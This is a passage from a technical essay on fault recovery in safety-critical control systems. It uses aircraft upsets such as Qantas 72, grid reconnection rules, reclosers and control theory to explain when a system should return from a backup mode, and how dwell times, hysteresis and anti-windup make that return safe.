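OSHA had earlier required the operator to start every stroke. Oregon OSHA says the federal agency came to see this requirement as outdated because other countries had used automatic starting safely, in one case for over 30 years. OSHA still required an approved outside organisation to validate the manufacturer's and employer's certifications. According to Rockford Systems' *Technical Report on PSDI*, none existed, so US employers could not use automatic starting. The same report cites a 2004 review in which OSHA estimated that the method would raise productivity by 24.3% on average. Requiring a human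 order can therefore slow production much more when every cycle needs one than when it is needed only after an occasional emergency stop.

A human order also reaches the machine through a button and a wire, either of which can fail, so the designer has to plan for faults in them as for faults in a sensor. DGUV analysed what happens if a reset button sticks, its wires short-circuit or electrical interference produces a brief pulse. Some of these faults can imitate a reset while the machine is waiting for one. The control system can catch a stuck button by checking that the reset signal is off when the protective device trips, and by accepting only a change in the signal. Filters can remove short pulses. But DGUV found that these measures do not reveal every fault immediately, so a second fault could still cause a wrong reset.

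### Cars: stability control comes back at the next start

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding off course. Manufacturers may let the driver switch it off, but the US standard FMVSS 126 requires it to return to its default mode at the next ignition cycle, whatever mode the driver had chosen. Transport Canada's *Electronic Stability Control Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025), which reproduces the US text, lists two exceptions for four-wheel drive. The first is a low-range setting for slow off-road driving. The second is a setting that locks the front and rear axles together on snow, sand or dirt, provided that the car still meets the standard's stability limits.

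This return follows a driver's choice rather than a fault, so there is no failed sensor to worry about. The main risk of leaving the system off is that the driver forgets to turn it back on. Without an automatic return, someone who switches it off to get out of deep snow could drive that way for months. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) introduced the requirement for stability control as part of a plan to reduce rollover crashes and the deaths they cause, so that driver would be losing important protection. An unwanted return does little harm, because a driver who still needs the system off can switch it off again.

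Restoring full protection when the driver turns the ignition on also helps because the car is normally standing still, so the change of mode cannot disturb it in a bend. An airliner that resets its control law on the ground has the same advantage, but it may have to fly for hours in the degraded mode first, whereas most car journeys are short.

Transport Canada requires the malfunction warning lamp to stay lit for as long as the malfunction exists and to go out at the next ignition cycle after someone has corrected it. A designer who applied the automatic return at ignition to a failed sensor would be using a rule from a case in which p is close to zero.

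### Power grids: automatic return after a delay

Rooftop solar systems, batteries and small generators disconnect from the grid when its voltage or frequency moves too far from normal. Standard 1547 from the engineering association IEEE (2018) sets the conditions for their return. By default, a unit waits until the voltage has stayed between 91.7% and 105% of its nominal value and the frequency between 59.5 and 60.1 Hz for at least five minutes. It then raises its output gradually over another five minutes. At sites with less than 500 kVA of generation, a unit may instead return at full power after an additional random delay of up to five minutes. A human can block the return through a "permit service" setting but doesn't have to approve each one.

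Each unit can measure the grid's voltage and frequency directly, so it has good evidence that conditions are back to normal. The larger hazard is that thousands of units return at once. According to a March 2023 guideline from NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, older units wait for up to five minutes and then return almost simultaneously. This tends to destabilise the grid while operators are restoring it after a blackout. The gradual rise and the random delay spread the return out. Drones or cars that all run the same software could face the same problem, because a return that is safe for one machine may not be safe for all of them together.

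Waiting also carries risks. When power returns after an outage, water heaters and other appliances with thermostats all switch on together, while local solar output has not yet returned. NERC warns that demand on the grid may then be significantly higher than before the outage. In 2017 NRECA, the association of US rural electric cooperatives, described a related danger in the older disconnection rules. If generators disconnect when the grid's frequency is already low, the frequency falls further, which can help cause a blackout.

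IEEE therefore treats short disturbances differently. A unit that stays synchronised with the grid through a brief voltage dip generally has to restore at least 80% of its earlier output current within 0.4 seconds after the voltage recovers. The five-minute delay applies only after a full disconnection. The A330's ten-second test also separates short disturbances from long ones, but after a long one the aircraft cannot return to full protection in flight.

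Automatic reclosers on power lines are switches that open when they detect a fault and close again after a short delay. Many faults on overhead lines are temporary, such as those caused by a lightning strike or a branch that touches the wire and falls away. If the fault is still there, the recloser opens again. After a set number of attempts, it locks out and stays open until someone resets it.

The lockout makes sense because each failed attempt is evidence that the fault is permanent. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of faults are temporary and that each temporary fault has a 75% chance of clearing before each attempt. The probability that the fault is permanent is then 20% before the first attempt, 50% after one failure, 80% after two and 94% after three. Further attempts would mostly send current into a damaged line, possibly one lying on the ground.

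An aircraft could count its returns in the same way, although a wrong return can do far more damage there than a failed reclosing. If p is 4.8% each time, the chance that at least one of four independent returns is wrong is almost 18%. An aircraft that flies through several patches of ice crystals could make four returns in a single flight.

### The case for latching and the case against it

A latch is simple to build and test because the system changes mode only once. It is also predictable, so a crew in latched alternate law knows the stick will behave the same way until landing and can plan the approach accordingly. The designer also does not have to decide when to trust a source that has just given false data.

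Latching also makes safety easier to prove mathematically. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) designed a Simplex-type system that never returns to its unverified controller after switching to the backup. At each step, the unverified controller proposes a series of moves, and the monitor simulates them to check whether they lead into the backup controller's recoverable region. If they do not, the system follows the last series that passed the check and then uses the backup "for all future time". The safety proof therefore does not depend on the unverified controller ever working properly again. But the system stops using that controller permanently after one failed proposal, even if the next proposal would have passed.

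Staying in the backup mode is acceptable when that mode is safe. An airliner without stall protection faces more risk the longer it stays in that mode, and a brief disturbance can remove the protection for hours, as it did on the Jetstar flight.

Latching the control law in alternate does not keep doubtful data out of use. The flight directors and the autopilot can return while the control law stays latched, and they rely on the same airspeeds that the control law rejected. One reason to treat them differently is that a pilot can disconnect an autopilot that responds wrongly, whereas envelope protection acts whatever the pilot commands. But the case for latching then depends on the greater harm of restoring protection wrongly, and a designer has to show that this harm outweighs the risk of flying for hours without protection.

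For pitot icing in cruise, the inequality often supports neither an immediate return nor a latch until landing. The ice usually clears quickly, and in the illustrative table another ten minutes in the degraded mode carries a penalty of 10 units, compared with 240 for the rest of the flight. A rule could use those minutes to gather evidence, allow a small number of returns during cruise and latch the degraded mode before the approach. This would be safe only if the evidence could distinguish correct airspeeds from ones that agree with each other but are wrong.

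## Confirming that the fault has cleared

Tests on the recovering data provide the evidence that a fault has cleared. Passing a test is weak evidence unless a source that was still faulty would probably have failed it. The simplest tests check one reading at a time. More demanding tests compare readings from different sensors, or check them against the physics of the machine or a record of earlier failures.

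### Range and rate tests

A range test rejects a reading outside the values the sensor could plausibly produce, and a rate test rejects one that changes faster than the machine can move. The A330 applies a rate test to its voted airspeed, with a limit of 30 knots in one second.

A range test has to accept readings that could occur in a real emergency. On Qantas 72, an A330 flight from Singapore to Perth in October 2008, the flight control computers received false angle-of-attack readings of 50.6 degrees. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report on the accident, notes that these values were within the range the sensor unit's own tests allowed. A limit of 30 degrees would have rejected them, but it would also have rejected correct readings from Air France 447, whose angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees during its stall.

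A rate test is better at catching a sudden jump. The true angle on Qantas 72 was about 2.3 degrees, and the computers read the sensors every 40 milliseconds. A jump to 50.6 degrees between two readings means a rate of about 1,200 degrees per second, which no airliner can reach. But if the false value then stays constant, the next readings pass the test, and the jump back to the correct value fails it. The software therefore has to store the value from before the jump. A frozen vane, like the two at Perpignan, passes both tests because its reading is plausible and never changes.

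### Voting among redundant sensors

Voting can reject the only correct reading, as it did at Perpignan. Airbus had encountered the same problem in December 1991 on a test flight of the A340, which shares its flight control design with the A330. The A340 has one angle-of-attack vane on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. Both right-hand vanes temporarily gave wrong readings, so the computers rejected the air data source that supplied the correct left-hand reading. Sideslip, a slight sideways movement through the air, can make the left and right readings differ in this way.

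Airbus redesigned the calculation to weight readings from each side of the fuselage equally. The computers averaged vane 1 on the left and vane 2 on the right, and used all three vanes only to check for disagreement. An average protects less well than a median, because a 48-degree error in one vane shifts the average by 24 degrees. The computers therefore had to exclude a suspect reading from the average while they checked whether its source had failed.

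### The confirmation window on Qantas 72

A confirmation window is how long data must stay bad before the system rejects them, or good before it accepts them. On the A330, the computers rejected an air data source for the rest of the flight if its angle of attack differed from the median by more than a threshold for over one second. To cover this window, they stored the last good value as soon as vane 1 or vane 2 deviated, and used it for 1.2 seconds.

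This worked for most faults. If a sensor failed permanently, the computers rejected it after one second, before the memorised value expired. If a sensor produced a single short spike, its reading was normal again by the time the computers needed it.

After the 1.2 seconds, the computers took the current average of vanes 1 and 2 without comparing it with the third vane and, for that one sample, without limiting how fast the average could change. Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest an old value could safely be used in a manoeuvre, so it required a fresh reading before the computers could memorise a value again. The computers went back to the sensor because a timer had run out, although no check had shown that the sensor was working.

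On Qantas 72, one of the three units that process air data and inertial data began sending false values about two minutes before the first upset. In many cases, its processor had combined the value of one quantity with the label of another, and it marked the false air data as valid. Airbus reproduced the first upset in a simulation with two spikes.

| Time since first spike began | Reading from unit 1 | Response of the flight control computers |
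|---|---|---|
| 0 s | False | Use the memorised 2.3°; start the one-second rejection timer |
| Before 1 s | Correct again | Keep the unit in use; continue with the memorised value |
| 1.2 s | 50.6°, second spike | Average 50.6° and 2.3°; accept about 26° |
| 1.2 to 1.6 s | 50.6° | Command the nose down |
| After 1.6 s | Correct again | Let the accepted value fall gradually |
| About 3 s | Correct | End the nose-down command |

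The rate limit made the upset longer. It was meant to soften sudden changes, but it let the false jump through and then slowed the return to the correct value. The captain promptly pulled the stick back, but this had no effect on pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

In response to the false angle, the angle-of-attack protection moved the elevator 4 degrees nose-down, and a function that counteracts a tendency to pitch up at high speed added another 6 degrees. If the averaged value had been above 30 degrees, the computers would have left normal law and the angle-of-attack protection would not have acted, so a larger sensor error could have done less harm.

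The aircraft pitched 8.4 degrees nose-down and threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened. A second, weaker upset followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth.

Between the two upsets, the crew returned a computer to service while the cause of its fault was still present. Each flight control computer has two channels that calculate the same command and check each other. The channels read the sensors at slightly different times, so the spikes made their results disagree, and the system reported faults in the computers. The crew correctly followed a cockpit message to switch the third computer off and on again. The computer's only problem was its input, and it failed again in the second upset because unit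 1 was still sending false data.

Airbus later removed the memorised value. The ATSB (2011) describes new checks on whether the three angles agree and a monitor for oscillation in each of them. Repeated short spikes can now count as a fault even if none lasts a second. If the monitor detects a problem, the computers reject the affected air data source for the rest of the flight, and the aircraft can stay in normal law with the other two.

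Until the new software was ready, Airbus told crews to switch off the affected unit when its inertial fault message appeared. In December 2008, the same failure occurred on another Qantas A330. The crew switched off the unit's air data part after 28 seconds, and no upset followed.

### Why the design review missed the fault

Airbus's safety assessment had already listed the outcome, a nose-down command from a false angle of attack that the crew could not counteract, and classed it as "hazardous". But the only cause it listed was two air data sources giving wrong values at the same time, with a calculated probability below one in a billion per flight hour. It did not include two spikes from a single source, 1.2 seconds apart.

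The maker of the sensor unit had not listed repeated spikes among the ways the unit could fail. Airbus knew spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight. It assumed the new calculation could handle any failure of a single unit. Its tests covered the problem found in 1991 and the failures it knew about. EASA told the investigators that a certifying authority would not generally look closely at such a change unless it arose from a known or high-profile problem.

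The ATSB concluded that engineers could probably have found the flaw by examining all types of input in each mode, especially at the transitions between modes. Doing this for a whole flight control system would be a huge task, but this piece of logic was small. There are 30 readings in 1.2 seconds, so varying only when the first spike ends and the second begins gives a few hundred combinations, which a computer can run quickly.

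Service experience would have been a slow way to find it. The accident was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The certification guidance allowed up to 10⁻⁷ per hour for a hazardous failure, so the observed rate was within the limit. But one event is weak evidence of the true rate. If the true rate were 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is above the limit, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no more than one event in that many flight hours.

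### Why agreement is weak evidence

A designer might require several good readings in a row before a return. Suppose that a faulty source looks valid in 10% of samples. If the samples are independent, the probability of three valid-looking samples in a row is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

But many faults persist from one sample to the next. If each false "valid" is followed by another with probability 0.9, the result is

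0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081

The faulty source is now 81 times as likely to pass, which can change the decision to return. Let r be the probability before the test that the fault persists, and f the probability that a faulty source passes. If a healthy source always passes, the probability p that the fault persists after a pass is

p = r × f / (r × f + 1 − r)

When r is 50%, the independent samples reduce p to 0.1%, but the correlated ones reduce it only to 7.5%. The illustrative limit for an airliner early in its cruise was 4.8%, so three good readings would permit a return if they were independent but not if they were correlated.

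With correlated samples, it takes 45 good readings in a row to bring f below 0.001. Reading the sensor twice as often does not shorten the wait. If the fault behaves the same way over time, the probability that one false "valid" follows another rises to about 0.95, so the designer needs 89 readings over the same period. The confirmation window therefore has to be long compared with the time a faulty source can look healthy.

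Sensors can also fail together. If three faulty sensors each have an independent 10% chance of giving the same plausible false value, all three give it with probability 0.001. Suppose that in 5% of cases a single cause, such as ice, gives all of them that value. The total probability rises to about 0.051, nearly all of it from the shared cause. Adding two more sensors of the same kind would only lower it to about 0.05. This is why matching airspeeds misled two of the crews in the BEA's study of pitot icing.

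### Comparison with an independent physical estimate

An independent estimate uses other sensors and a physical law to calculate what the suspect sensor should be reading. When an aircraft's wings are level and the air is not rising or sinking, its angle of attack is roughly

α = θ − γ

where θ is the pitch angle and γ is the angle of the flight path above the horizontal. Qantas 72 was in level flight with its nose about 2 degrees up. An angle of attack of 50.6 degrees would have meant a descent at 48 degrees, or about 35,000 feet per minute at its cruising speed. The aircraft was holding its altitude, so the reading had to be false.

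The same comparison would have supported the high readings on Air France 447, which was falling at 10,000 feet per minute with its nose up. The comparison can therefore distinguish a false reading from a real stall, which a fixed limit of 30 degrees cannot. According to the ATSB, comparing pitch with angle of attack could have prevented the Qantas flaw or reduced its effect, as could range checks and rate limits on each input.

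The comparison is only approximate, because rising air can change the true angle of attack without immediately changing the flight path. At the speed of Qantas 72, air rising at 10 metres per second adds more than 2 degrees. The threshold has to allow for such gusts, so the check will miss small errors. The pitch and flight path have to come from a different unit than the angle of attack. On Qantas 72, the unit that sent the false angles also produced false inertial data, although it marked almost all of that data as invalid.

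### Memory of past failures

A source that has failed before is more likely to be faulty when it next looks healthy, but the system can take this into account only if it keeps a record of failures. ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) confirms that the 2005 upset of a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 happened because the software did not use its record.

The aircraft's main air data and inertial unit had six accelerometers. Number 5 failed in June 2001 and produced falsely high values. The unit stopped using it, and the aircraft's maintenance computer stored the fault. But the unit's start-up software did not check the stored record whenever the aircraft's electrical system restarted. When number 6 failed on 1 August 2005, the software correctly excluded it but started using number 5 again to calculate accelerations for the flight controls. The unit's navigation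 calculations did not use number 5.

The error had been in the software from the start, but other functions suppressed its effect in one early version. A 1998 revision, meant to make workshop repairs easier, exposed it again. The revised software in the sensor unit could also put a part back into use after a temporary fault if it detected no further fault, but it had no reliable record of which parts had failed permanently.

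The false accelerations made the aircraft climb to about 41,000 feet while its speed fell from 270 to 158 knots and the stall warning sounded. The upset would have been worse if the flight control computers had not compared the accelerations with those from a separate backup unit and limited the effect of the false values. Boeing had added this function to guard against bad data from the main unit, and kept it even after its analysis and tests indicated that such data could not occur.

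The captain was flying by hand. His display looked normal again as the aircraft descended through 20,000 feet, so he engaged the left autopilot, but the fault was still present. The aircraft banked to the right and pitched down. He disconnected the left autopilot and tried the right one, with a similar result.

The 777 had flown for more than four years with the first failed accelerometer. The unit was designed to tolerate such a failure, and neither Boeing nor the regulator required the airline to replace the unit until a more serious message appeared. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, a paper in NASA's archive, uses the upset as its case study. Failure masking occurs when a system tolerates a fault so well that nobody notices how little protection is left. Four other units of the same type had also lost two accelerometers without any reported false output. Most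 failed accelerometers read zero, so the software error could stay hidden until one failed with a high reading.

The manufacturer then corrected the software and tested the new version by making several parts fail, switching the power off and on, and checking all the outputs.

Records also matter in maintenance. The unit whose failure led to 119 injuries on Qantas 72 in 2008 had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006. The crew on the 2006 flight saw false stall warnings for about 30 minutes before they switched the unit off. Maintenance staff realigned and tested it, found no further problem and left it in service.

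This decision was reasonable at the time. ATSB's interim report on the accident, *In-flight upset* (2009), says that maintenance staff found no fault in most of the units that Qantas crews had reported, and that those units then worked without further problems. Passing a ground test is therefore usually a good reason to put a unit back into use. But it is much weaker evidence against a rare intermittent fault, especially one that disappears after a power cycle. This failure had occurred only three times in over 128 million hours of unit operation.

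Airlines generally recorded such problems by aircraft and type of equipment, not by individual unit, so a unit's history was hard to follow once it moved to another aircraft. The ATSB recommended that the records for safety-critical units include every reported problem. However, it found that better records would not have prevented the Qantas accident, because this unit's history was not unusual enough to prompt an investigation.

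Each part needs its own fault record that survives a restart. The software should read the record before using the part again, and only a repair or a test that can reproduce the fault should clear the record.

### Flying on an estimated airspeed

If an independent estimate is good enough, a system can use it in place of the missing data and may not have to leave its normal mode. The Boeing 787 and Airbus A350 can show pilots a speed that does not come from the pitot probes. Airbus also offers a backup speed scale for older types, including the A330. The original version shows coloured zones based on angle of attack, and pilots have to switch off all three air data units to see it. Losing two of those units already puts an A330 into alternate 2 law, so this version helps pilots fly in the degraded mode but does not restore normal law.

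An aircraft can stay in the normal mode on an estimated speed only if the control law accepts the estimate and the designer has shown that the law's protections still work despite the estimate's errors. Showing the estimate on the display is not enough. How far the 787 and the A350 use their estimates this way has to be confirmed from the manufacturers' documents.

The lift equation gives one such estimate from weight, load factor and angle of attack. Errors in weight have little effect because speed depends on the square root of weight, so a 2% error changes the estimate by only 1%. Errors in angle of attack matter much more. Suppose the lift coefficient in cruise is 0.5 and changes by 0.1 per degree. At a true speed of 270 knots, a vane that reads one degree too high gives an estimate of 246 knots, and one that reads one degree too low gives 302.

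A frozen vane is more dangerous. In level flight, lift equals weight, so a constant angle of attack gives a constant speed. If the vane freezes at 270 knots and the aircraft then slows to 200, the speed estimated from the vane stays at 270. Envelope protection would receive a false angle and a false speed that agreed with each other because both came from the same vane. The estimate also becomes unreliable close to a stall, where lift no longer rises steadily with angle of attack, and it needs different values for each flap setting.

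A second method estimates airspeed by subtracting the last wind calculated before the fault from the inertial units' ground velocity, so it needs neither the pitot probes nor the vanes. Its error grows as the wind changes. If a headwind drops by 20 knots, the estimate becomes 20 knots too high. An airliner in cruise covers about 15 kilometres a minute, and the wind near a storm can change considerably over that distance, so the method suits a minute or two of icing better than the rest of a flight.

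A frozen vane can make the lift-based estimate wrong, while a change of wind can make the inertial estimate wrong. If a recovering pitot probe agrees with both estimates for longer than a faulty probe usually appears healthy, that is much stronger evidence of recovery than agreement among three probes. But the system must not update its stored wind from the suspect probe during the test, because the inertial estimate would then soon match the probe even if the probe was still wrong.

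## Setting thresholds and timers, and handing over control smoothly

A system that returns to its normal mode as soon as its data pass their tests may fall back again a moment later if conditions have only just improved. Thresholds and timers limit this repeated switching. The handover needs separate logic to avoid jolting the machine, because the normal mode takes over while the machine is already moving, with its control surfaces deflected and perhaps a pilot holding the stick.

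### Two thresholds instead of one

Suppose a system switches to its backup controller when a measured quantity passes a limit and returns to the normal controller as soon as the quantity is back inside. Close to the limit, sensor noise then determines the mode. If the true value sits exactly on the limit and each reading is equally likely to fall on either side, the mode changes at about half of all readings, or about 12 times a second at the A330's rate of one reading every 40 milliseconds. This rapid switching, which control engineers call chattering, can also happen without noise if the backup brings the quantity back inside the limit and the normal controller pushes it straight out again.

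Hysteresis prevents this by setting a stricter condition for returning to the normal mode than for staying in it. Designers often reduce a machine's state to a single number that grows as the machine gets further from safety. For a drone that should fly along the middle of a corridor, the number in this example is V = x², where x is the drone's sideways distance from the centreline in metres. The drone falls back when V reaches 1, at 1 metre from the centreline, and returns when V has dropped to 0.25, at 0.5 metres.

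If the backup shrinks x at a rate of 0.4 per second, the distance after t seconds is

x(t) = e^(−0.4t)

and it reaches 0.5 metres after ln 2 / 0.4, or about 1.7 seconds. If the normal controller can push the drone outward by at most 0.2 metres per second, the next fallback is at least (1 − 0.5) / 0.2 = 2.5 seconds away. A full cycle therefore takes at least 4.2 seconds, however noisy or badly behaved the normal controller is within that speed limit.

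A stricter return threshold makes the cycle longer, but the drone also spends more of its time in the backup. The last column of the table assumes the worst case, in which the normal controller always pushes outward at full speed.

| Return distance | Time to recover | Shortest time to next fallback | Share of time in backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 35% |
| 0.5 m | 1.7 s | 2.5 s | 41% |
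| 0.25 m | 3.5 s | 3.75 s | 48% |
| 0.1 m | 5.8 s | 4.5 s | 56% |

Tightening the return threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 metres more than triples the recovery time but less than doubles the time to the next fallback. A very strict threshold may also be impossible to reach. If a steady crosswind pushes the drone outward at 0.2 metres per second while the backup is flying it, the distance settles at 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 metres. With a return threshold of 0.5 metres or less, the drone never crosses the threshold and stays in the backup although nothing is broken. The designer therefore has to set the threshold above the settling distance for the worst wind in which the drone should still return.

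Sensor noise can narrow the gap. If position readings can be off by 0.05 metres in either direction, the drone may return at a true distance of 0.55 metres and fall back at 0.95, which cuts the shortest interval from 2.5 to 2 seconds. The outer threshold also needs a margin, because the backup must be able to recover the drone when it takes over. With the same noise and a quarter-second switching delay, the true distance could be 1.1 metres when the backup takes over, so the recoverable region has to extend at least that far.

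The A330's airspeed rule has no hysteresis of this kind, because its limit for return (50 knots) is looser than its limit for fallback (30 knots). A drop of 40 knots that never recovered would still pass the test for return. The wider limit probably allows for a real change of speed in the ten seconds before the test. The rule instead prevents repeated switching by testing once and then latching.

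### Stable controllers that are unstable together

Fast switching can do worse than wear out actuators. Two controllers can each bring a machine safely to rest and still drive it out of control if the system alternates between them. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, give an example with two variables, which one can read as a position error and a velocity. At each time step they change as follows:

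position(next) = 1.05 × position + 0.5 × velocity

velocity(next) = 1.05 × velocity + command

The first controller reacts strongly, with a command of −3.20 × position − 2.58 × velocity. The second is gentler, with a command of −0.69 × position − 0.83 × velocity. Either controller brings position and velocity to zero when used alone.

A machine starts with a position error of 1 and no velocity. After one step under the first controller, its position is 1.05 and its velocity is −3.2, so it is moving quickly towards the target at zero. After the next step, its position is −0.50, slightly past the target, whichever controller is active. If the first controller is still active, the velocity has reversed to +1.54 and the machine is heading back to the target. If the second, gentler controller has taken over, it has not braked enough, so the velocity is still −1.43 and the machine is moving further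 away. If the system keeps switching controllers at every step, the error eventually grows by about 18% every two steps and is thousands of times larger after 100 steps.

A dwell time prevents this by making the system stay in each mode until the effects of the last switch have died down. Nakamura and colleagues require every controller to satisfy

‖x_t‖ ≤ κ ρ^t ‖x_0‖ + βW

Here x_t contains all the variables t steps after the controller takes over, and ‖x_t‖ is their overall size. κ ≥ 1 allows for temporary growth before the controller brings the state under control, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which the bound shrinks at each step. W is the largest possible disturbance, and β describes how strongly disturbances affect the state.

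Without disturbances, a controller that stays in charge for τ steps leaves the state at most κρ^τ times as large as it found it. If that factor is below 1, the state shrinks from one switch to the next, whatever the order of the controllers. Taking logarithms of κρ^τ < 1 gives

ln κ + τ ln ρ < 0

and therefore

τ > ln κ / ln(1/ρ)

With κ = 4 and ρ = 0.8, the limit is 1.386 / 0.223, or about 6.2, so the system must stay in each mode for at least seven steps. Seven steps give 4 × 0.8⁷ = 0.84, a reduction of at least 16% between switches. Six steps would give 1.05, which doesn't guarantee a reduction.

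The shortest permissible dwell time copes badly with disturbances. At the moments of switching, the proof by Nakamura and colleagues limits the state to

‖x_0‖ + βW / (1 − κρ^τ)

The second term falls from 6.2βW with seven steps to 1.75βW with ten. Between switches, the state can still grow to about κ times its size at the last switch, so the designer has to check that this temporary growth also stays within the safe limits.

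For the two controllers in the example, κ is 5.2 and ρ is 0.78, which again gives seven steps. Nakamura and colleagues simulated the system 300 times with costs chosen to encourage frequent switching between the controllers. Without the dwell time, the state became much larger. In another set of simulations, where the costs varied at random, leaving out the dwell time made little difference. Ordinary tests could therefore miss the problem, because it appears only with certain patterns of switching.

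The formula gives a sufficient but not necessary condition, so many systems can switch faster without trouble. If there is only one variable and both controllers shrink it at every step, κ is 1 and no dwell time is needed. For more complicated systems, κ and ρ are hard to find. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) points out that computing a dwell time normally requires full knowledge of the dynamics. It proposes an algorithm for linear systems that estimates a dwell time for each mode from operating data, with a bound on the error. For a neural network, a designer may have no proven values of κ and ρ.

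### Timers, measured conditions and a limit on returns

A return system should treat modes differently, although the dwell-time formula treats them all alike. A timer that holds the machine in a safe backup reduces performance, but one that holds it in a failing normal mode can destroy the machine. Hespanha et al. (2003) warn that with a fixed dwell time, the active controller's performance may become unacceptable before the next switch is due. In some nonlinear systems, the state can grow without limit in a finite time.

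In the corridor example, suppose a gust pushes the drone outward at 1 metre per second just after it has returned to the normal mode at 0.5 metres. It reaches the fallback limit in half a second. If a timer held it in the normal mode for two seconds, it would be 2.5 metres from the centreline before the backup could act. The timer should therefore delay only the return to the normal mode, not the switch to the backup. Under ordinary conditions, the gap between the two thresholds already keeps the normal controller running for a minimum time, and a stronger disturbance carries the drone across that gap sooner, so the backup can take over sooner.

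A fixed timer also expires whether or not the backup has succeeded. A 1.7-second timer would suit the drone as long as the backup works at its usual rate of 0.4 per second. If a weak motor reduced that rate to 0.1 per second, the drone would still be 0.84 metres out when the timer expired, and it could switch to the backup again 0.8 seconds later. If the return depended on the measured distance instead, the drone would stay on the backup for the necessary 6.9 seconds. On Boeing's 737 MAX, the MCAS function could push the nose down again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, even if the angle-of-attack reading was still false.

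Measured conditions have the opposite weakness, because they depend on the sensors being right. A failed position sensor may report that the drone is back at the centreline when it is about to hit the wall. Designs that return control to a neural network once the state is inside a chosen region also depend on measuring that state correctly. After a sensor fault, the system therefore needs both a measured condition and a confirmation window.

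Neither stops a persistent fault from causing repeated fallbacks. In the corridor example, the 4.2-second cycle would still allow 14 fallbacks a minute. A lockout counter ends the sequence by latching the backup after a set number of returns, as reclosers do on power lines.

The number of returns to allow depends partly on the acceptable total risk. If each return has a 4.8% chance of being wrong, a designer who accepts a 10% chance of at least one wrong return per flight can allow two returns (just over 9%) but not three (almost 14%). After an early fallback, the fault is more likely to be persistent, so the second return should need stronger evidence than the first.

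Lengthening the wait after each failed return is a simple way to require that evidence. Suppose the system allows three returns and falls back again immediately if the fault is still present. With a 30-second wait before each return, all three are used up after 90 seconds, before a two-minute episode of pitot icing has ended. With waits of 30, 60 and 120 seconds, the third return comes 210 seconds after the first fallback and would probably succeed.

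The counter also needs a rule for when to reset. On the Jetstar flight in October 2009, the autopilot disconnected again forty seconds after the crew had re-engaged it. A counter that reset after thirty seconds of normal operation would have done so between the two failures and might never have reached its limit. The counter should reset only after a period much longer than the usual interval between repeated failures, and switching the computer off and on should not reset it.

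### What can go wrong at the moment of handover

Even a well-timed return can disturb the machine if the normal controller starts from out-of-date values. Many controllers, including the A330's C\* law, contain an integrator, which adds up the error over time. While the backup is in control, the normal controller's command has no effect, but its integrator may keep adding up errors, a problem called integrator windup. When the normal controller takes over again, its command may be far from what the machine needs.

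Windup also happens within a single mode, when an actuator reaches its limit. *Anti-Windup in PID Control* (Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the integral term keeps growing even though the actuator can't respond further. When the disturbance ends, the controller first has to reduce the accumulated value, so the process recovers slowly or overshoots. A controller that is out of command has the same problem, because in both cases the machine receives a different command from the one the controller calculates.

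Stored trim settings can also be out of date. On Air France 447, the tailplane moved by 10 degrees in alternate law. If normal law had resumed with the old setting, its elevator commands would have been wrong because they didn't account for that movement. The normal mode should start from the tailplane's measured position and allow for the time a slow surface needs to move back.

The same stick input can also have a different effect after the return to normal law. On the A330, moving the stick sideways deflects the ailerons directly in alternate 2 law but commands a roll rate in normal law. A pilot in alternate 2 might hold a fifth of full left stick to keep a heavy right wing from dropping. If full stick in normal law commands 15 degrees per second, the same input will command a left roll of 3 degrees per second once normal law returns, and after ten seconds the aircraft will have banked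 30 degrees. The problem is smaller in pitch because alternate law already uses C\*.

One remedy is to return to full protection only when the stick is close to neutral. But with stick inputs as large as those on Air France 447, this condition could block the return when the pilot most needs stall protection. The system could instead apply the condition only to roll, and switch as the stick passes through the centre from side to side. It could also treat the held input as the new neutral position and remove the offset over several seconds, as long as a display shows the pilot the change.

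### Matching the old command

A handover without a jump in the command is called bumpless transfer. When control returns to the normal controller, the simplest method sets that controller's integrator to the value that makes its output match the backup's current command.

Take a controller that moves an elevator to correct a pitch error e:

command = 2 × e + I

The integral term I grows by e degrees each second. When the system falls back, I is 1 degree and the error e is 0.5 degrees, so the command is 2 degrees. The backup then flies the aircraft for ten seconds. Its target pitch is slightly different, so the error stays at 0.5 degrees. The aircraft now needs 4 degrees of elevator because it has slowed.

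If the integrator keeps running, I rises from 1 to 6, and the normal controller takes over with a command of 7 degrees, so the elevator jumps from 4 to 7 degrees. If the integrator is frozen at fallback instead, the command is 2 degrees, as it was ten seconds earlier, and the elevator jumps 2 degrees the other way. For a smooth handover, the command has to match the elevator's current position of 4 degrees, so I has to be 4 − 2 × 0.5 = 3 degrees.

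Tracking anti-windup achieves nearly the same result continuously. At each time step, the controller adds a correction to its integral term in proportion to the difference between the command the machine actually receives and the one the controller has calculated:

I(new) = I(old) + K_i T_s e + (T_s / T_t) × (actual command − calculated command)

K_i is the integral gain (here 1 per second), T_s is the length of a time step, and T_t is the tracking time, which sets how fast the integrator follows. Caparroz and colleagues use this formula for actuators at their limits. It works for a waiting controller if the actual command is the backup's. After several tracking times, the two terms balance, and the calculated command differs from the actual one by

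T_t × K_i × e

With a tracking time of 2 seconds, the remaining difference is 1 degree. With 0.5 seconds it is 0.25 degrees.

| Treatment of the integrator | I at return | First command | Jump from 4° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps running | 6° | 7° | +3° |
| Frozen at fallback | 1° | 2° | −2° |
| Tracking, T_t = 2 s | 4° | 5° | +1° |
| Tracking, T_t = 0.5 s | 3.25° | 4.25° | +0.25° |
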